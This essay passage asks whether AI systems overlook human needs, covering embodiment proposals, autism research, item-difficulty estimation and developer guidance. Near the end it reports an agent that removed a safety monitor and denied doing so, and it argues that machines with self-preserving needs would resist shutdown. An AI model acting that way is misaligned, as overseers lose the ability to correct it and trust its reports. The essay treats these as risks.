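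Ars Technica reported in October 2025 that no hospital had yet deployed such a system. Muhammad Aurangzeb Ahmad, a researcher, was preparing to test models on data from a Seattle hospital. According to *Should an AI copy of you help decide if you live*, he can confirm a prediction only if the patient survives and recovers enough to say whether it was right. The test would therefore leave out everyone who died, including those who died because somebody predicted, rightly or wrongly, that they would refuse treatment.

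### When misunderstanding runs both ways

People who talk every day can still misread each other. Psychologists long attributed trouble between autistic and non-autistic people to a deficit in the autistic person's ability to work out what others were thinking. In 2012 Damian Milton, an autistic sociologist, argued that the failure is mutual, because two people who experience the world very differently will each find the other hard to understand. He called this the "double empathy problem". Non-autistic people seldom notice their own part in it, because most people around them communicate as they do.

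Suppose a manager tells an autistic employee, "You might want to look at that report again." He looks at it again and sends it back unchanged. She thinks he is being difficult. He thinks she has changed her mind, because she never said the report was wrong. On the older view, he failed to take a hint. Milton argues that she failed too, because she didn't predict how he would understand her.

There is good evidence that non-autistic people contribute to the problem. In 2017 Noah Sasson and colleagues reported that observers who were shown short recordings formed worse first impressions of autistic people than of non-autistic people. The difference disappeared when observers only read what the people had said, so the observers were reacting to voice, face and movement rather than content.

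Milton's idea also suggests that autistic people should understand one another better than they understand non-autistic people, but experiments testing this have had conflicting results. In 2020 Catherine Crompton and colleagues had 72 adults pass a story along chains of eight people. Chains of autistic people preserved as much of the story as chains of non-autistic people, while mixed chains lost more. But there were only three chains of each kind, so one or two forgetful people could have changed the result considerably.

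Crompton and colleagues repeated the experiment with 311 people and published the results in 2025. This time the mixed chains did as well as the others. This larger experiment is better evidence, and it counts against the claim that autistic and non-autistic people generally exchange information badly. It supports the earlier finding that autistic people pass on information to one another as well as non-autistic people do. Participants still tended to enjoy conversations more with people like themselves, so a conversation can convey the facts and leave both people uncomfortable. Retelling a story also doesn't require anyone to take a hint or notice that a colleague is upset, which is where the manager and her employee went wrong.

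NeuroBridge, an AI tool that researchers at Tufts University presented in 2025, has the non-autistic person do the adapting. The user talks with an AI character who is direct and takes words literally, as many autistic people do. In four situations, the user chooses what to say, sees how the character understands it and gets feedback. A manager, for example, could learn to say, "Please correct the figures on page two by Friday."

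Twelve non-autistic people tried NeuroBridge, an AI tool with a direct, literal autistic character. Afterwards they better understood how autistic people may interpret language, and all of them described autism as a difference that other people need to understand. Most also thought the tool portrayed autism accurately, although none of them was autistic. The researchers therefore warned that users may readily accept an AI's portrayal of a disability even if it is wrong. Not all autistic people are direct and literal, and a manager who expects her autistic employee to be like the character may stop listening to him. In a more demanding test, autistic people would talk with users and non-users of the tool, without knowing which were which, and report who had understood them.

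## Would a body make AI more reliable, or can having no needs help?

The models in these tests often knew enough to meet the needs they overlooked. One possible reason is that a model never suffers from its own mistakes, since it doesn't have to eat the meals it plans or use the forms it builds. Some neuroscientists conclude that AI systems need something like a body. The opposite argument is that a system without needs has an advantage over people, because it can't mistake its own needs for someone else's.

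### The case for a body

Kadambi, Aziz-Zadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Embodiment in Multimodal Large Language Models*, argue that AI researchers have concentrated on bodies that act in the world, such as robots, and neglected the states inside a body. In people, signals such as hunger and warmth influence attention, memory and emotion. These signals differ from sights and sounds because they track conditions, such as temperature and blood sugar, that can kill a person if they stray too far from normal. Kadambi and colleagues propose giving models internal values for things like energy and heat stress, which would change over time and affect what counts as rewarding for the model. *AI can describe human experiences but lacks experience in an actual 'body'*, a UCLA Health press release about the version of the paper published in *Neuron*, says these values could track how uncertain or overloaded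 the system is instead of copying biology. In the release, Marco Iacoboni, one of the paper's senior authors, argues that a system without internal penalties has no intrinsic reason to avoid overconfident errors.

Having a body with needs can't be enough to prevent overconfidence, though, since the couples who predicted each other's opinions were still badly overconfident. A signal that tracks a model's confidence could well be useful, for example by prompting it to ask a patient another question. But an engineer can build that signal without giving the model anything like hunger.

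The paper's best-known illustration, a point-light display, has little to do with needs. It shows a person as about a dozen dots on the joints. People see the figure almost immediately, even in a single still frame. When Kadambi and colleagues showed such a frame to Google's Gemini 2.0, it described a constellation. Newer versions did much better, but all three models the researchers tried, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, then one of Google's best, failed when the picture was tilted by 20 degrees.

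A UCLA Health press release attributes people's success to a lifetime of bodily experience, but it also mentions that newborns, who have never walked, recognise these figures. Gemini also improved from one version to the next without acquiring a body, and Kadambi and colleagues expect further training to help. Even a model that recognised every figure might not realise that the man in the picture needs to sit down. To test the claim about needs, researchers would have to compare models with and without internal states on a task like planning the father and daughter's day out. When Kadambi and colleagues wrote, nobody had built internal embodiment into a model of this kind.

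People born with little or no ability to feel pain provide better evidence that feeling matters. In *Is pain the price of empathy?*, Danziger, Prkachin and Willer (2006) found that these people rated written descriptions of painful situations much as others did and were about as good at recognising pain in faces. But they gave lower and more variable pain ratings than the comparison group when they watched videos of people getting hurt without any cry or grimace.

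The participants had evidently learned a great deal about pain from other people and could use that knowledge when someone described or showed pain, but they tended to underestimate it without that cue. A model is in a similar position when a cook asks for a soup recipe and doesn't mention her sore hands. The condition is rare and the study was small, but it suggests that feeling a need matters most for noticing it unprompted. The participants also had the rest of a human body and had grown up among people who felt pain, so the study can't show how a system with no needs would do.

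### Machines with something to lose

In 2019, Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio proposed building robots that have to keep themselves intact. The robots would have soft bodies full of sensors to register damage and strain, and their overriding goal would be to stay within survivable limits. Living things do this too, for example by sweating when they overheat, and biologists call it homeostasis. Man and Damasio argued that such a machine would have its own reasons to care how things turn out, and that it would treat others well if its feelings depended on how they felt.

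Kadambi and colleagues cite simulations in which agents helped one another only when their internal states were linked. If one agent's energy falls whenever its partner's does, sharing food becomes the best way for it to look after itself. A hungry agent without that link eats the food.

So the agent seems to be helpful because its rewards are tied to its partner's energy, not because it gets hungry itself. Engineers could likewise tie a travel planner's rewards to whether the father got his lunch on time, without giving the planner an appetite. An agent's own hunger could plausibly help it recognise hunger in others if they are simulated agents with identical bodies, but a robot's body differs from a person's.

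A warehouse robot might work at full speed for eight hours, stop when its battery runs low, and charge for two. A person slows down gradually, needs water and the toilet before she needs a meal, and may be unable to eat what the canteen serves. If the robot planned her shift by assuming her needs were like its own, it would probably leave out most of her breaks. A system without needs would not be misled in this way, because it would have no needs of its own to generalize from.

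A body could still help by collecting facts that people leave out of their writing. A robot that pushes open a café door can record how much force it took, and one that carries a pot of boiling water to the sink can record the weight. A robot can take these measurements without getting tired, but someone has to tell it how much a person with arthritis can lift.

### Whose needs come first?

A system with needs of its own may also put them before people's. Kadambi and colleagues propose one test that would require an agent to keep its energy and temperature stable by resting or seeking "food", even when this conflicted with its task. An agent that scored well might be a poor carer, because it could leave a patient waiting on the toilet while it recharged. Human carers need breaks too, but hospitals arrange cover for them.

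A machine that exists to keep itself going would also have a reason to resist being switched off. AI companies are trying to prevent this. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, in September 2025 the company added a section called "No other objectives" to its Model Spec, the public document on how its models should behave. That section rules out self-preservation as a goal. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) explains that the October 2026 version also requires the model to support attempts to correct it or shut it down.

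But leaving out bodily needs doesn't make a system obedient. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*). That agent had no bodily needs. A system pursuing any goal can get in people's way, so a need to recharge would add another source of conflict.

Another objection concerns the machine's own welfare. Ma, in *Embodiment without Body*, distinguishes between a system that functions as if it owned a body and one that feels that it does. The first might protect a damaged arm and adjust its movements without experiencing anything, and Ma considers the gap between this and real feeling a significant unsolved problem. This distinction creates a dilemma for those who want machines with needs. If a robot's hunger is only a number that affects its behaviour,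 the robot doesn't know what hunger feels like, and any benefit has to come from the number's effect on what it does. If the robot does feel hungry, engineers will have created something that can suffer in order to make it serve people better.

Nobody knows how to tell which of these has happened, and companies already disagree about existing models. Goa (2026) reports in *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won’t Say What It Protects* that since 12 November 2026 Anthropic has banned sustained and needless cruelty to its Claude models. One of them, Claude Opus 4.6, estimated a 15 to 20% chance that it was conscious. That estimate is weak evidence, since the model learned to talk about consciousness from people. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, rejects the idea that AI could be conscious. Adding hunger and pain to such systems would make the dispute more serious.

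### The advantage of having no needs

People tend to judge others by their own reactions, as when someone who has just had breakfast plans a day for others without lunch. A language model doesn't get hungry or full, so neither state can distort its judgement. A nurse at the end of a double shift might get to sit down if she decides that a patient can wait, but a model gains nothing from that decision. A blind cook who would hesitate to ask a neighbour to read ten labels can also ask a model to read a hundred.

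However, a model with no reactions of its own still starts with assumptions. It learns from the writing of people who had reactions, and averaging over millions of them removes only the assumptions on which they differ. A travel writer who loves long walks may cancel out one who hates them, but if nearly all travel writers could manage stairs, the model is likely to assume that a traveller can too. Coding agents seem to have acquired their assumptions about the default user in this way.

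A model can also project its own abilities onto people. A good way to test for this is to ask models what learners find difficult, because their answers can be checked against exam results. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (Li et al., 2025) compared more than 20 models' estimates of question difficulty with the actual difficulty for human test-takers, in subjects including medicine and mathematics. Larger models were not reliably better at this. The models' estimates converged on one another's rather than on the human results, and being good at answering the questions often got in the way of judging their difficulty. Telling a model to answer as a weaker student didn't solve the problem, because it struggled to imitate the student's limits.

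Razavi and Powers (2025) had more success in *Estimating Item Difficulty Using Large Language Models and Tree-Based Machine Learning Algorithms*. They asked a language model to rate the difficulty of 5,170 reading and mathematics questions for children in the first years of school. Its ratings correlated moderately to strongly with the real difficulties, but were often less accurate for the youngest children. The predictions improved when the model only described features of each question, such as its vocabulary, and a conventional program learned from children's results how much each feature mattered. The best correlation with this method was 0.87.

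Chen's tests of newer models fit this pattern. The models overrated some people's sight when they answered as those people, but predicted a group's results fairly well when they answered as themselves. So models do make something like the human error of projection, though they project their abilities rather than their appetites. Asking them to predict people's results instead of answering as those people reduces the error.

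Teachers overestimate learners too, which education researchers call the expert blind spot. But a teacher can remember finding fractions hard, or at least watch a child get stuck on them. A model that has never found fractions hard in any comparable way depends on records of children who did. Schools test children constantly, so there are an enormous number of these records, but nobody collects similar data on how long visitors to a castle can go without sitting down.

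### How far do human designers resemble AI?

Research on human designers only partly applies to AI, because AI systems differ from designers in several ways that affect how well they can account for human needs.

Most of the designers in the research lacked one need and shared nearly all the others with their users. A model lacks them all, which is a reason to expect it to be worse at noticing and weighing needs than the research on humans suggests. That research can't show how much worse, because every designer has had some needs.

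A developer may know nothing about motor neurone disease, while a model has probably learned from thousands of accounts of it by patients, families and doctors. This should help the model most in describing rare needs correctly, where an individual designer's experience is least likely to be enough. It helps less with needs that people seldom write about.

Another possible advantage of AI is that it can ask people what they need. A developer usually finishes the form before she knows who will use it, so she has to guess what customers need or recruit some to ask. A chatbot talks to each person when he needs something, and can easily ask him a question in his own language. For the couples, asking worked far better than imagining. But a chatbot's ability to ask helps only if it does ask, and asks the right person. A coding agent that builds a booking form can question the developer who assigned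 the work, but not the blind customer who will use the form next month.

A model is usually less likely than a human guide to find out what happened afterwards and learn from it. If the café was closed and the father became ill, the daughter may never return to the conversation. She may even have rated the plan highly when she received it, before they had tried to follow it. Architects and web developers also often hear nothing from the people they have failed. But an AI company can study far more conversations than any architect has clients, so it could discover problems that no single designer would see. To do so, it would have to ask people what happened afterwards as well as what they thought of the answer.

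The last difference is scale. OpenAI (2025) said its systems interact with hundreds of millions of users, so a need that one model fails to account for can go unmet in many places. Suppose each of 20 airlines has a 50% chance of launching a booking form that blind customers can't use. If a different developer builds each form and their mistakes are independent, the chance that a blind customer can't use any of the forms is about one in a million (0.5^20). If all 20 airlines use the same model, and it either always makes the mistake or never does, the chance is one in two.

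Real developers are not independent. They copy one another's code and have made the same six common errors for years, so the first figure is far too low. A shared model still removes some of the variety that lets customers go elsewhere when one design fails them.

A correction to a model can spread as widely as a fault. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes an update to ChatGPT's default model, made with more than 170 mental health experts, to improve its responses to people in distress. With the update, 65 to 80% fewer responses fell short of OpenAI's standards. It would be impossible to retrain every friend and helpline volunteer in the same way. But the figure measures how well responses met OpenAI's own standards, not whether people felt better. The company also had to know about the problem before it could fix it. Distress is common and attracts newspaper coverage,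 while a fault that affects one user in a thousand may go unnoticed in every copy of the model.

Scale thus makes AI safer when somebody monitors a need and more dangerous when nobody does. This is a good reason to test models on rare needs more thoroughly than anyone would test a single designer.

### What developers tell their models

Companies that build AI systems have published guidance on how the systems should judge what is good for people. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, from October 2026, says that models need to understand human intentions and values to use good judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation. The company reorganised its guidance around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

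Two of these values are especially relevant to needs. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), care includes paying attention to the circumstances of the people affected, and supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. A model that followed both would mention the hills and stairs on a walking tour and let the father decide whether to go. None of the five values concerns what the model feels or lacks, although OpenAI added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" in August 2026.

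OpenAI also warns against two opposite mistakes, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes. A model that follows instructions only literally fails people in situations they didn't foresee, as when someone asks for a day of sightseeing and gets a plan without lunch. But a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" replaces that person's judgement with its own. OpenAI says the model should consider how the user might respond to overlooked consequences and raise them where appropriate, but must not treat its guess about what the user would eventually decide as a decision the user has made.

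This is sensible advice for a system that has never been hungry, because it has the model speak up when it guesses that someone has a need, but leaves the decision to someone who can feel that need. The guidance on social needs is similarly cautious. Since October 2025, a section called "Respect real-world ties" has discouraged behaviour that could isolate people or make them emotionally reliant on the model. The principles for teenagers, added that December, state that AI can't replace real-world care.

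Anthropic's constitution for Claude, in the version published in January 2026, suggests that Claude ask what an excellent human professional would do in its position, then adjust for the ways it differs from one. The differences it lists include having no biological needs, often being unable to check who it is talking to, and running as many copies that make the same mistakes. But it brings up biological needs in connection with Claude's moral status, not as a reason Claude might overlook someone's need to eat.

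Under its constitution, Claude should judge what is good for users by considering their long-term well-being, without being paternalistic, and by drawing on what humanity has learned about being a good presence in someone's life. That knowledge is probably the best source available to a system without needs of its own, but models also learned from it what kind of user to assume by default.

All of this guidance describes how companies want their models to behave. Constantin notes that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases.

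Bodily needs create many difficult cases. Suppose a student asks at two in the morning for a plan to revise until her exam at nine. The model can point out that she would probably do better with some sleep, then write the plan if she still wants it. It is harder to know what an agent should do if it is rearranging the father's day after a cancelled train and can't reach him. It can keep only the castle tour he was looking forward to or the lunch he may need.
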